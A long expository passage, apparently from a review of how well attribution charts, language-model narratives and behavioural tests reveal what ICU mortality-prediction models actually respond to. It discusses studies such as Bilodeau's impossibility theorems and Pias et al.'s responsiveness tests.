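If a chart correctly shows which inputs matter to a prediction, removing those inputs should change the prediction. To test this, researchers rank one patient's inputs by attribution, remove the top tenth, run the model again and record how far the predicted risk falls. They repeat this with larger shares, and then with inputs chosen at random. If removing the top-ranked inputs doesn't lower the predicted risk more than removing random ones, the method hasn't identified the inputs that matter to the model.

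Suppose a risk of 0.40 falls to 0.15 without the top tenth of inputs, but only to 0.38 without a random tenth. The fall of 0.25 is the explanation's comprehensiveness. Researchers also try the opposite and keep only the top tenth. If the risk is then 0.35, those inputs are nearly enough to produce the prediction on their own. The remaining fall of 0.05 is the sufficiency, for which, confusingly, a low figure is good. A common summary, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), averages the falls over $K$ shares of increasing size:

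$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[F(x) - F(x_{\setminus k})\bigr]$$

Here $F(x)$ is the risk for the full record, and $x_{\setminus k}$ is the record without the $k$-th share of top-ranked inputs.

The difficulty is deciding what it means to "remove" a reading. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tries three versions. If a patient's heart rate is 140 at 15:00, the first version deletes that reading, and the second replaces it with the median of all patients, perhaps 85. The replacement may put a normal heart rate beside a collapsing blood pressure. As with the filled-in records that SHAP uses, the output may then change because the record is strange rather than because heart rate mattered.

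The third version inserts the patient's own nearest reading, say 138 from 14:00. Yeo and colleagues prefer it because it produces the most realistic patient. But it removes little information, so a heart rate that has been dangerously high all day can seem unimportant.

Correlated vital signs also complicate tests that remove one input at a time. Many intensive care patients have two blood pressure readings, one from a cuff and one from a line in an artery. Suppose a model adds 0.20 to the predicted risk if either is low. When both are low, removing one doesn't change the prediction, because the other is still low. Someone who tested each reading separately would conclude that the model ignores blood pressure, although removing both lowers the predicted risk by 0.20.

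*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that a single group of correlated inputs is enough to make attribution to individual inputs fail, even for very simple functions, but it also proves a positive result for attributions to whole groups. Grouping by organ system, which two of the Bristol doctors wanted for readability, might therefore also make a chart more accurate, provided the correlated inputs end up in the same group. In shock, blood pressure and urine output can fall together, but grouping by organ system would separate them.

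### Random weights and rival methods

*Sanity checks for saliency maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) describes another test, which changes the model instead of the patient's record. It replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers and computes the attributions again. The randomized network contains nothing learned from data, so if the attributions hardly change, they can't have shown what the trained network had learned.

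A mortality chart from an untrained network could look plausible. Integrated gradients multiplies the model's response to an input by the distance between the patient's value and the reference. Suppose lactate is four standard deviations above average and sodium is a tenth of one above. If a random network responds about equally to both, lactate gets an attribution 40 times as large. The most abnormal results then rise to the top of the chart, where a doctor expects them. A chart that changes with the weights has passed the test, but it may still divide the risk wrongly among the inputs.

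The easiest test is to compare two methods on the same patient. Disagreement is hard to interpret, because both methods can be right by their own definitions. For the patient with raised lactate and a vasopressor, Shapley values attributed 0.20 to lactate and occlusion attributed 0.30. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a published example in which SHAP and integrated gradients differ and nobody can say which is correct.

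Agreement between methods is also weak evidence, since two methods can make the same mistake. In the Los Angeles study, the masks and KernelSHAP shared 39 of their top 50 features. However, both treated "no change since the last hour" as the neutral state, so any error from that choice would probably appear in both rankings.

### What an attribution cannot settle

A doctor who sees that lactate contributed 0.20 to a patient's risk will probably assume that the model would predict a lower risk if lactate came down a little. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this doesn't follow. Here are two invented models in which only lactate differs between the patient and the reference:

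| Lactate (mmol/L) | Risk, model A | Risk, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (reference) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| 3.5 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 4 (the patient) | 0.30 | 0.30 |

SHAP and integrated gradients necessarily assign lactate an attribution of 0.20 in both models, because both methods are complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the patient's risk and the reference risk. But if lactate falls from 4 to 3.5, the predicted risk goes down in model A and up in model B.

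The theorem covers every method that is complete and also linear. Linear here means that if a model simply adds up separate effects, each input gets the attribution it would get on its own. For any attribution and any behaviour near the patient, some model has both. A user who wants to know whether the risk rises or falls with lactate, and who has only the attribution, is therefore bound by

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

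in the worst case, which is no better than guessing.

The result requires that the reference include values some distance from the patient's, and that the type of model be able to form functions out of joined straight pieces. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this, but linear models can't, and attributions describe linear models correctly. Boosted trees change their output in steps, so the proof doesn't strictly cover them, although both models in the table could just as well be step functions.

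The theorem concerns models that could exist but that training might never produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained models. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight public datasets: five tables, on subjects such as wine and credit approval, and three image collections. They used the attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output responded much to the input, then changed the inputs to check. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that examine only inputs close to the one being explained, including LIME and plain gradients, sometimes did much better on the tables. None of the datasets came from intensive care, so the attributions' error rate for mortality models could be lower or higher.

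Defenders of SHAP can fairly reply that it was never meant to answer these questions. It divides the gap between a patient's prediction and a reference prediction, and lactate's share of that gap is 0.20 in both models above. But researchers do use it to answer such questions. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival result.

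Their remedy is to ask the model directly. For lactate, this means changing the 4 to 3.5 and running the model again. If the question is whether the model responds to an input anywhere within a range of width $\delta$, a user can try $n$ random values. The chance of detecting a response of at least $\varepsilon$ is

$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

where $L$ limits how steeply the output can change. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. Checking ten inputs jointly takes about 20,000 runs, because the number of combinations grows so fast. At a tenth of a second each, roughly what a prediction took in Los Angeles, that is about half an hour. A hospital could afford this before installing a model, but not every hour for every bed. The guarantee also fails for boosted trees, whose jumps have no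 limit on steepness.

A developer can also deliberately build a heavily biased classifier whose LIME and SHAP explanations look innocuous, as *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed. A supplier's attribution charts therefore don't prove that its model is unbiased.

### Removal tests on hospital records

In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026), Fan, Wu and colleagues applied the removal test to records from MIMIC-IV. They trained three networks on each of three tasks: predicting death, length of stay, and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). They then compared six attribution methods with random highlighting on about 1,000 samples.

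Integrated gradients and SHAP beat random highlighting in all nine combinations of network and task. LIME and DeepLIFT (a faster relative of integrated gradients) each did worse than random highlighting in three combinations, and GIM (a method designed for language models) did worse in two. Chefer's method, which weights a network's attention maps by gradients, was the most faithful overall. It beat integrated gradients in four of the six combinations where the network had attention layers.

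Fan and colleagues call SHAP and LIME computationally infeasible because explaining all 137,778 samples in the mortality dataset would take an estimated 300 hours with SHAP and 64 with LIME. At SHAP's rate of about eight seconds a sample, a 20-bed unit making hourly predictions would need just over an hour of computing to explain the day's 480 predictions. Speed is therefore a problem for auditing a whole population, but not necessarily at the bedside. Hourly intensive care records would take longer to explain than the diagnosis codes and laboratory results used in this study.

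Yeo and colleagues scored faithfulness and plausibility separately. They trained five kinds of network to predict death, readmission and long stays from the first 48 hours of 28,626 intensive care stays in one Boston database and 46,140 in its successor. They measured faithfulness with the AOPC, using the patient's nearest reading as the replacement. For plausibility, they checked whether the highest attributions fell on measurements that indicate severe organ failure according to the SOFA score. A plausibility score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

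Their own method, a sparse autoencoder, translates the network's internal numbers into a dictionary of recurring patterns, each tied to particular variables and hours, and then selects the patterns that drive a given prediction. The table shows the results for two of the five networks: a pretrained transformer and STraTS, which is designed for irregularly timed measurements.

| Method | Faithfulness, transformer | Plausibility, transformer | Faithfulness, STraTS | Plausibility, STraTS |
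|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.076 | 0.589 | 0.016 | 0.536 |
| TSR (rescaled gradients) | 0.054 | 0.573 | 0.071 | 0.595 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.051 | 0.549 | 0.067 | 0.577 |
| Dynamask (smooth learned mask) | 0.032 | 0.503 | 0.034 | 0.494 |
| WinIT (removal over time windows) | 0.030 | 0.611 | 0.032 | 0.621 |
| Attention weights | 0.019 | 0.539 | 0.016 | 0.551 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.011 | 0.517 | 0.029 | 0.513 |
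| Random | 0.003 | 0.502 | 0.007 | 0.502 |

WinIT was the most plausible method on both networks, but its faithfulness was less than half that of the most faithful method. A hospital that chose its display by asking doctors which chart made the most sense might well pick WinIT. Dynamask produces the kind of smooth mask that Yadav and Subbian recommend, but its plausibility was no better than chance.

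The highest plausibility score, 0.621, is not far above 0.5. The networks may rely on many things besides severe organ failure, or SOFA, which Yeo and colleagues themselves call a coarse proxy, may be a poor benchmark.

The sparse autoencoder was the most faithful method on four of the five networks, but on STraTS it did no better than attention weights. It had an advantage because the researchers trained its selection step to choose patterns that reproduce the prediction and whose removal changes it, which is close to what the test measures. This can't fully explain its lead, because the same training applied to the network's raw internal numbers reached only 0.038.

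SHAP methods also performed differently in the two studies. KernelSHAP was reliable in the first, while TimeSHAP, which groups the oldest hours, was barely better than random in the second. The variants, data and test settings all differ, so clinicians can learn little about faithfulness from a supplier's statement that its model "uses SHAP".

Faithfulness can also change when a model is applied to different patients. Yeo and colleagues took a network trained on the older Boston records and applied it to patients admitted from 2014 onwards. Its AUROC barely changed (0.861 and 0.864), but the faithfulness of integrated gradients fell from 0.086 to 0.045. A hospital would therefore have to measure faithfulness on its own patients, as it would calibration.

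### When a language model writes the explanation

Hou and Wang's participants liked written reasons best, and several groups now use language models to produce them. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a small language model to explain the mortality predictions of a boosted-tree model. The boosted-tree model uses the first 24 hours of data and had an AUROC of 0.855.

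The researchers compared each narrative with the three inputs that had the largest SHAP attributions. They measured overlap as the number of inputs on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If each list has three inputs and they share one, the overlap is 0.2. Narratives from a single prompt averaged 0.171, and half of them had no input in common with SHAP's top three. A four-step version that also applied clinical guidelines averaged 0.077, but its plausibility score was slightly higher (0.700 against 0.671).

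Only 14 patients had both kinds of narrative and a SHAP ranking, so the difference between the two versions may be due to chance. SHAP is also an imperfect standard. Still, low overlap is expected, because the language model received the patient's data and the predicted risk but nothing about how the mortality model had calculated that risk. A larger language model would probably write medically sounder narratives, which would make them more plausible but no more faithful to the mortality model.

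The language model didn't receive the same data as the mortality model. The researchers removed implausibly low blood pressures and converted a temperature apparently recorded in Fahrenheit before passing values to the language model, but they left the mortality model's inputs unchanged. If one of these errors had raised the predicted risk, the narrative could not have mentioned it, although a doctor would want an explanation to reveal this kind of problem.

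Yeo and colleagues also tried narratives, and found that their autoencoder's advantage came largely from the labels a language model had written for its dictionary entries. Without those labels, the narratives were no longer clearly better than ones based on ordinary attributions. Yeo and colleagues warn that a language model's medical knowledge lets it write a fluent explanation from any source.

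A closer link is possible if the language model also makes the prediction, but this approach can fail. In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026), some of them at AITRICS, first asked two general language models to write out their reasoning before predicting death or survival for 3,228 patients. One model assigned a probability of at least 0.9998 to its chosen answer for every patient, which makes the score useless for ranking patients by risk. In 72% of cases, the prediction already appeared in its reasoning just before the answer. The reasoning also tended to include only evidence for that prediction.

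TRIAGE therefore trains a language model to write one case for death and another for survival, and to give a risk without first stating a verdict. To test whether the risk depends on the cited evidence, the researchers erased the measurements mentioned in some or all sentences of the case for the predicted outcome, using data from 1,000 patients. Agreement with the original predictions fell steadily as they erased more of the cited values, and was below chance once all of them were gone. Erasing the same number of values at random, as a control, hardly affected agreement.

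This is much better evidence of faithfulness than a narrative from a separate program can offer, but the control is too easy to beat. A case for predicting death mostly cites abnormal values, while a random selection contains many normal ones. A doctor who had never seen the model could probably pass the same test by listing the patient's worst results. A stricter control would erase equally abnormal values that the text doesn't mention.

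The researchers also erased the evidence for half the sentences and had the model write new rationales. Another language model rated how much of each original sentence remained, from 1 (retained) to 5 (absent). Sentences that had lost their evidence averaged 4.63, and the others 1.86. So the rationales depend on the record, and only 1.3% of them cited something that wasn't in it. This makes the rationales easier for a nurse to check against the chart, but it doesn't show that the predicted risk depends on them.

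In a case study, Jang and colleagues compare their rationale with integrated gradients applied to STraTS. For a patient who survived, integrated gradients attributed a higher risk of death to full consciousness and a lower risk to low bicarbonate, which can indicate too much acid in the blood. These attributions make no clinical sense, as Jang and colleagues point out, but they could accurately describe a network that has learned something odd. Changing the coma score in the record and running STraTS again would help show whether they do.

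### The case against explaining single predictions

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue from failures of this kind that current explanation methods are unlikely to achieve what people hope for in decisions about individual patients: earning the trust of staff, making the AI's decision process transparent and reducing bias. They recommend thorough validation of the model instead. Babic and colleagues made a similar argument in the same year. They say that explanations produced after the fact give users a false impression that they understand the model better, which they call "ersatz understanding", according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*.

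A short chart can't fully represent a network with millions of parameters, but it can still help explain one, because every useful explanation simplifies. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, which collects arguments from both sides, quotes a comparison with the ideal gas law. The law describes no real gas exactly, yet it helps people understand how gases behave. Physicists have measured where it breaks down, such as at high pressure. Nobody has done this for the attributions of an hourly mortality model, so a doctor can't tell for which patients they fail.

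*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) accepts some of the criticisms but defends the usefulness of explanations in clinical care. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (2022) takes a middle position and proposes minimum standards that depend on the situation and its risks. An explanation would need to let doctors and patients understand the clinical implications, but it would not have to be exhaustive. The proposal is sensible, but for a mortality score the minimum would have to include a test of faithfulness, because GPT-4's reasons in Hou and Wang's survey were also easy to understand.

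The philosopher Alex London holds that accuracy matters most and, like Abgrall and colleagues, points to treatments that doctors use without knowing why they work. *“Just” accuracy?* partly agrees but argues that a fair procedure for distributing scarce medical resources requires explanations. If a hospital used a mortality score to decide who gets the last intensive care bed, the family of the patient who didn't get it would have a strong claim to the real reason. Giving them a plausible but unfaithful reason would arguably wrong them more than giving them none.

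Ghassemi and colleagues limit their argument to individual patients, so it doesn't rule out a review of the whole model before installation. Bilodeau's results are still a reason to confirm each suspicion from that review by changing the input. The same method works at the bedside. For the slipped oxygen probe, the software can replace the doubtful reading with a normal one and show the new risk next to the old one, without dividing the risk among the inputs.

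## Does the risk rise when the patient gets worse?

Replacing a doubtful oxygen reading and running the model again is a way to check one patient's prediction. Researchers can test the model itself in the same way if they write down beforehand how the output should change. For example, if a patient's breathing rate goes from 16 to 40 breaths a minute and nothing else changes, the predicted risk of death should rise. The researchers edit the record, run the model on both versions and compare the results. If the risk stays the same or falls, the model has failed the test, even if its AUROC is high and its charts look sensible.

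Software engineers call this behavioural or black-box testing, because the tester needs only the inputs and outputs. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) applied it to language programs that were as accurate as humans on standard benchmarks, and found severe bugs in how they handled basics such as negation.

For a mortality model, a tester can state several kinds of expectation:

- no change, for example when only the bed number differs
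- direction: the risk should rise when the breathing rate becomes dangerous
- order: of two patients who differ in one respect, the sicker should get the higher risk
- level: the risk should be high enough to trigger an alert

A level is the hardest to justify, because someone has to know how likely such a patient is to die.

### 177,507 cases, nearly all from five patients

Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) at Virginia Tech ran a very large test of this kind in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*. They trained models on two public benchmarks. One has 21,139 records from MIMIC-III, the older Boston database, and 13.2% of them ended in death. The other has 30,681 records from eICU, a multi-hospital database, and 11.5% of them ended in death. Each model uses 48 hours of data on 17 variables to make a single prediction of whether the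 patient will die in hospital. The models aren't hourly, but two of the three main ones are LSTMs, like the Danish and Los Angeles models.

The third is a logistic regression, which adds up 714 summary statistics with fixed weights. One LSTM is small. The other, a "channel-wise" LSTM, processes each variable separately before combining them and has 20 times as many parameters. The researchers calibrated the models and chose alert thresholds, which were 0.22 in the tests described here.

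They then picked five real patients who had survived and whose values were in the healthy range. To make a test case, they replaced one vital sign for all 48 hours with values around a chosen level, such as 6 breaths a minute, and left everything else unchanged. They repeated this for every level that occurs in the database. Changing one vital sign gave 7,075 cases, changing two gave 42,500 and changing more than two gave 126,950. They added 970 cases with different coma scores and 12 in which the patient gradually deteriorates. More than 99% of the 177,507 cases are variations on these five patients, about 35,000 for each.

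The researchers labelled a case as a death if a vital sign stayed in the critical range. A model passed if its predicted risk exceeded the threshold.

| Test | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vital sign abnormal throughout | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
| Several abnormal throughout | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |
| One vital sign getting worse | 2 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
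| Three vital signs getting worse | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

When only one vital sign was abnormal, none of the three models raised an alert for very slow breathing or low blood sugar. The regression responded to low oxygen saturation, but neither LSTM did. The channel-wise LSTM predicted a risk of 0.01 to 0.08 for a body temperature below 34 °C and an average risk of 0.05 for rapid breathing.

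The regression did worse than its 6.2% suggests. When the researchers made six vital signs dangerously high at once, its predicted risk fell below that of the healthy original in every case. This kind of regression can raise the predicted risk for high values of an input or for low values, but not for both. Thirteen of the 17 variables, including temperature, had negative weights, so high values mostly lowered the predicted risk.

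The 12 deteriorating cases came from three other survivors and a method called gradient ascent. It calculates how the LSTM's error would change with each value in the record, moves the values a small step in the direction that increases the error, and repeats:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \nabla_x L\bigl(f(x), y\bigr)$$

Here $x$ is the record, $\eta$ the step size, $f(x)$ the predicted risk and $L$ the error measured against the patient's real outcome $y$. Because the patient survived, the error grows as the predicted risk rises, so each step produces a record with a higher LSTM-predicted risk. Two doctors agreed that all 12 resulting records should count as high-risk.

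The LSTM detected eight of the 12, twice as many as either of the others. The comparison is unfair, though, because the method had pushed the records towards the LSTM's threshold. Its average risk for the detected cases was 0.22 to 0.23, so a slightly higher threshold would have removed most of its lead.

Pias and colleagues also tested a transformer, which did better than the LSTM. Its predicted risk rose for both high and low systolic blood pressure, but it missed slow breathing and high fever. They tested two boosted-tree models, XGBoost and AdaBoost, whose predictions barely changed when vital signs were altered, although both had done well on ordinary test patients. This is a reason to test the hourly models that use boosted trees, such as iMORS.

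### A patient who doesn't move

The Glasgow Coma Scale adds up three scores: eye opening (1 to 4), speech (1 to 5) and movement (1 to 6). Lower scores are worse. Suppose two patients both open their eyes spontaneously and speak coherently. One doesn't move at all, even in response to pain, and scores 1 for movement, for a total of 10. The other bends the arms abnormally in response to pain and scores 3, for a total of 12.

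The channel-wise LSTM gave the patient who doesn't move a risk of 0.01 and the other patient a risk of 0.58. When speech was also worse, bringing the total to 8, the risk was still close to zero, although a total of 8 or less counts as a severe injury. The smaller LSTM made a similar mistake by giving a much lower risk to a patient with a total of 7 than to one with a total of 9. The regression gave every severe case a risk of at least 0.3.

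Less movement should not reduce the predicted risk from 0.58 to 0.01 when everything else is equal. Clinicians can recognize this error without knowing either patient's true risk.

The way the researchers encoded the scores probably contributed. They entered each movement score into the networks as a separate category, so the input didn't indicate that 1 is worse than 3, and the networks had to learn this from patients with each score. The regression received the scores as ordinary numbers, so its output could only rise or fall steadily along the scale. Pias and colleagues suggest that a simpler model may suit such scores better, but their regression differed from the LSTMs in both simplicity and encoding. They could separate the two effects by retraining the LSTMs with numeric scores.

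Some of these combinations are also very rare. A patient who talks coherently but shows no movement at all may have a spinal cord injury, or a nurse may have entered the wrong score. The networks had probably seen few such records in training. The error shows that their output can be arbitrary for unusual records, but they may still judge typical brain injuries correctly, where all three scores tend to fall together. However, a typing error can produce an unusual record for any patient.

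### The 66% figure

According to the study's abstract, the models failed to recognise 66% of the injuries. Virginia Tech's press release, *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations*, turned this into a forecast that hospitals relying on current models would miss 66% of critical injuries. Axios' *AI failed to detect critical health conditions* (2025) a little more carefully attributed the failure to "some" models, but it also referred to injuries that could lead to death in hospital.

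The 66% describes cases that the researchers made, not real patients. The word "injuries" fits only the coma scale cases, since the rest have abnormal vital signs. The researchers don't explain in the main text how they calculated the 66%. Averaging the six percentages in the table gives 36.5% detected and 63.5% missed, which is close. Any such average combines models that a hospital would never use together and depends on how many cases of each type the researchers chose to make.

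The labels are a bigger problem. Doctors reviewed 18 cases, and the researchers inferred the other 177,489 labels from published normal ranges. This approach can go badly wrong. When the researchers tested models of five-year breast cancer survival in the same paper, they counted even tumours smaller than 20 mm as cases for which a model should predict death. Yet every patient in that database had breast cancer, and only 12.7% died within five years. A model that correctly predicted survival for a woman with a small tumour would have failed the test.

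Abnormal vital signs likewise signal a higher risk of death, but few patients who have them die soon afterward. *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients* cites more than 8 million published observations with the early warning score NEWS. Of the patients who scored 5 or more, 1.78% died within 24 hours, compared with 0.06% of those with lower scores. These percentages don't apply directly to intensive care patients, who are much sicker, or to 48 hours of abnormal values, which are worse than a single abnormal reading. The roughly thirtyfold difference still supports the expectation that risk should rise with abnormal vital signs, but not that one abnormal vital sign should push it above 22%. If the channel-wise LSTM raised a patient's predicted risk from 0.01 to 0.08 because of severe hypothermia, the study would count this as a failure, even though the predicted risk had risen eightfold.

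Many of the test patients are very unlikely to exist. For example, someone whose oxygen saturation is dangerously low for two days would not keep a calm pulse and normal breathing throughout. The researchers used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far their cases were from the training data. It was 33.4 for the cases with several altered vital signs, compared with 12.4 for ordinary test patients from the same database. They concede that poor results are "somewhat expected" at that distance, but call them unacceptable for clinical use because the conditions could occur in real life.

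A mortality model could do harm by showing a reassuring 3% risk of death to a doctor checking scores from another room while the patient is taking six breaths a minute. A nurse doesn't need the model to notice the slow breathing, because the bedside monitor sounds an alarm. The concern therefore has some merit, though this danger differs slightly from the one the press described.

These criticisms don't affect the findings that compare two outputs, because those findings don't depend on the labels. The LSTMs put some coma scores in the wrong order. The regression predicted a lower risk after six vital signs had become dangerous. Several models responded to one end of a vital sign's range but not the other. However, these were research models the team had trained itself, and the study didn't test VC-MORS or any other product in clinical use. The code is public, so other groups could repeat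 the tests on such a product, but nobody seems to have published an independent replication or rebuttal.

### Similar accuracy, different behaviour

Researchers can also test a model without outcome labels. In *What Do You See in this Patient?*, van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2021) took 9,829 admission notes from MIMIC-III and made copies that differed only in the patient's stated age, gender or ethnicity. They ran three language models on all the copies and compared the average predicted risk of death in hospital. They ignored the real outcomes, partly because a record shows only one of many courses an illness could have taken, and partly because past treatment may have been biased.

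The models PubMedBERT, CORe and BioBERT share an architecture and had their final training on the same notes. Their AUROCs for mortality were similar, at 0.843, 0.840 and 0.826, but their responses to age differed much more. CORe's predicted risk climbed with age and followed the death rates in the training data, including many of the random fluctuations. PubMedBERT's risk rose slightly after 60 and more steeply after 90. BioBERT's hardly changed until the note described the patient as over 90. Age is a well-established risk factor, so BioBERT fails a simple test of whether predicted risk rises when it should. Clinicians could not tell this from its AUROC, which is less than two points below the best.

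The average predicted risk for the same patients also differed between the three models, at about 0.33, 0.24 and 0.12, so at most one of them can match the real death rate.

When a note described the patient as transgender, all three models predicted a lower risk, by at most 1.6 percentage points. The training data contained only seven such notes, and van Aken and colleagues suspect that most of these patients were young. If so, the models could underestimate the risk for an older transgender patient. Mentioning any ethnicity also lowered the predicted risk slightly. A behavioural test can detect these changes, but people with medical knowledge have to judge whether they are appropriate.

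Such differences between equally accurate models are called underspecification. The training data and the accuracy target allow many different models, and incidental choices, such as the random numbers used to start training, determine which one is produced. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) discusses a recurrent network that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. Critics had asked whether its learned associations agree with physiology. According to the paper, underspecification makes the answer ambiguous, presumably because equally accurate versions of the network can behave differently. A supplier who retrains a mortality model on newer data therefore has to repeat the behavioural tests, even if the AUROC hasn't changed.

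### Why attribution charts can miss these failures

Pias and colleagues also ranked the inputs by importance. Oxygen saturation ranked 15th for the LSTM, which fits its weak response to low oxygen. But glucose and temperature ranked high, and the model still responded inadequately to dangerous values of both.

For temperature, the reason is fairly clear. Activity inside the LSTM changed sharply between 34 and 36 °C and hardly at all at higher temperatures. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 patients are cold and five others have a fever above 41 °C. Temperature adds 10 percentage points to the predicted risk of each cold patient and nothing to that of the five with a fever. Its average contribution across all 1,000 patients is 1.5 points, which could put it near the top of a ranking. If the model did respond to fever and added 30 points for each of the five, the average would rise only to 1.65, so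 a reviewer can't tell from the ranking whether the model responds to fever.

A chart for one of the feverish patients would faithfully show a contribution of zero for temperature. But displays usually list the largest contributions first, so the zero would be at the bottom or off the screen, and the doctor would have to notice that temperature is missing from the top of the list. For the many patients whose temperature is normal, no chart shows what the model would predict at 41 °C.

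Tests of faithfulness that use only ordinary patients don't show how the model responds to extreme values either. An explanation method can pass a removal test on a thousand such patients' records, and clinicians still won't know how the model responds to a rate of six breaths per minute.

### More realistic test patients

A tester can also start with a sick patient and improve a value, rather than make a healthy patient sick. *Vital Trace* (2026) does this for a model that its developers constrain with a clinical protocol. If mean arterial pressure is below 65, the developers set it to 75. If oxygen saturation is below 92%, they set it to 95%, and they make similar changes to breathing rate, lactate and creatinine. They then count how often the predicted risk falls. This avoids inventing illnesses, but a corrected blood pressure can still be inconsistent with the rest of the record. The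 count includes falls of any size, so a drop from 0.400 to 0.399 would pass.

*Resolving Prognostic Heterogeneity Among Patients with Identical Illness Severity Scores in Sepsis* (2026) uses unedited patient records, so every combination of values occurred in a real patient. For each patient, the researchers compared the change in a learned score over the treatment window with the change in lactate, using only lactate values that staff had measured. Among 1,854 patients, the correlation was 0.39. It was higher in patients with higher initial lactate, rising from 0.25 to 0.55. The links with blood pressure and creatinine were much weaker. However, many things change together when a patient gets worse, so the score may have followed something other than lactate.

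A compromise is to edit several values together in ways that could really happen. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, describe a general method for this. The tester specifies which changes are possible and what follows from them, for example that the pulse quickens when oxygen saturation falls. Software then generates many versions $x'$ of the record and estimates the share that produce a given output, such as an alert:

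$$\rho(x) = P\bigl[f(x') \in \text{target outputs}\bigr]$$

The method also determines how many versions are enough. To conclude that fewer than a share $\tau$ of the possible versions would trigger an alert, with a probability of at most $\alpha$ of being wrong, the tester needs at least

$$n > \frac{\log \alpha}{\log(1-\tau)}$$

versions, none of which triggers one. For $\tau = 1\%$ and $\alpha = 5\%$, that is 299. Cheon and colleagues demonstrated the method on predictions of reoffending, content moderation and language models. For intensive care, someone would first have to write down how vital signs move together, and the result would be only as good as that description.

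In *DeVisE*, Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) extended van Aken's approach to vital signs. They took 1,001 notes on intensive care patients and changed one item at a time, such as raising a heart rate from 89 to 120, to produce 166,731 altered versions. They asked eight large language models to predict death and length of stay, and measured how often the prediction moved in the expected direction and whether it moved further for more severe values. The models differed substantially on both measures, and standard accuracy figures obscured these differences.

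Some of the expectations are doubtful. The test classes a systolic blood pressure of 120 to 139 as "high" and therefore worse than 90 to 119. For an intensive care patient, 125 is hardly a worse sign than 92, but a model that predicted a lower risk at 125 would score worse on the test. A hospital should have its own intensive care doctors check each expectation before it counts a failure against a model.

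### Attempts at a remedy

Pias and colleagues tried three ways to give critically ill patients more influence in training, but none helped much, and some responses got worse. Two were standard methods that generate artificial records from those of patients who died, and the third gave deaths more weight. The artificial records stay close to the existing ones, so they add little in the extreme ranges where the models had failed. *Cardiac mortality prediction in patients undergoing PCI* (2025), which concerns patients treated for narrowed coronary arteries, reports modest gains from adding artificial fatal cases, but the improved model still found only 10% of the deaths in the test data.

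Pias and colleagues would rather build medical knowledge into the process. Fixed rules or a large language model could identify obviously critical patients before the mortality model makes a prediction. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues' results are a reason to run the same tests on the language model before using it. *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* describes a method that converts trained models into rules, which experts then refine. The method reportedly performed better than the original models, though at predicting unstable circulation and breathing, not death. An expert who reads such rules can at least notice if none covers very slow breathing.

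None of these methods helps when the deterioration isn't in the record. *Continuous predictive mortality risk monitoring after allogeneic hematopoietic stem cell transplantation* tested three groups of models on patients who had received donor stem cells. With a lenient alert rule, each group detected more than 90% of the patients who died. All three missed one patient, whose predicted risk never exceeded 18%, because the decline didn't show clearly in the recorded laboratory values. In *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients*, a model built on eight bedside observations predicted death within 24 hours better than NEWS, with an AUROC of 0.790 against 0.707. Mental state, effort of breathing and the look of the skin were among the observations that indicated deterioration well. If nobody records such signs, a mortality model can pass every behavioural test and still show a low risk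 for a patient who is visibly getting worse.

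## Is the model responding to the patient or to the care given?

An intensive care record reflects staff decisions as well as the patient's condition. A lactate result exists only because someone ordered the test, and a normal blood pressure may be due to a drug. A model trained on such records can predict deaths accurately from what doctors and nurses do, and its AUROC won't show whether the predictions depend on the illness or on the staff's response to it.

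### How staff decisions enter the record

Staff take measurements more often when they are worried about a patient, so the number and timing of measurements reflect their concern. Drug doses and ventilator settings depend on both how ill the patient is and how the doctor decided to treat them. Some patients have a limit on treatment, such as an order not to attempt resuscitation. When staff and family agree on comfort care, nurses typically stop the vasopressor and routine blood tests and give drugs for pain and breathlessness. Death often follows soon, and a model could predict it from these changes alone.

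Ho and colleagues, who built the Los Angeles model, give the hypothetical example of a drug that doctors use only while withdrawing life support from dying children. A model could treat the drug as a sign of death, which would defeat the purpose of finding something staff can change. Their own model's AUROC approached 1 in the last hours before death or discharge. They attribute this to the growing amount of data and the shrinking time to the outcome. Comfort care may also have contributed, since the model's inputs include drugs and procedures.

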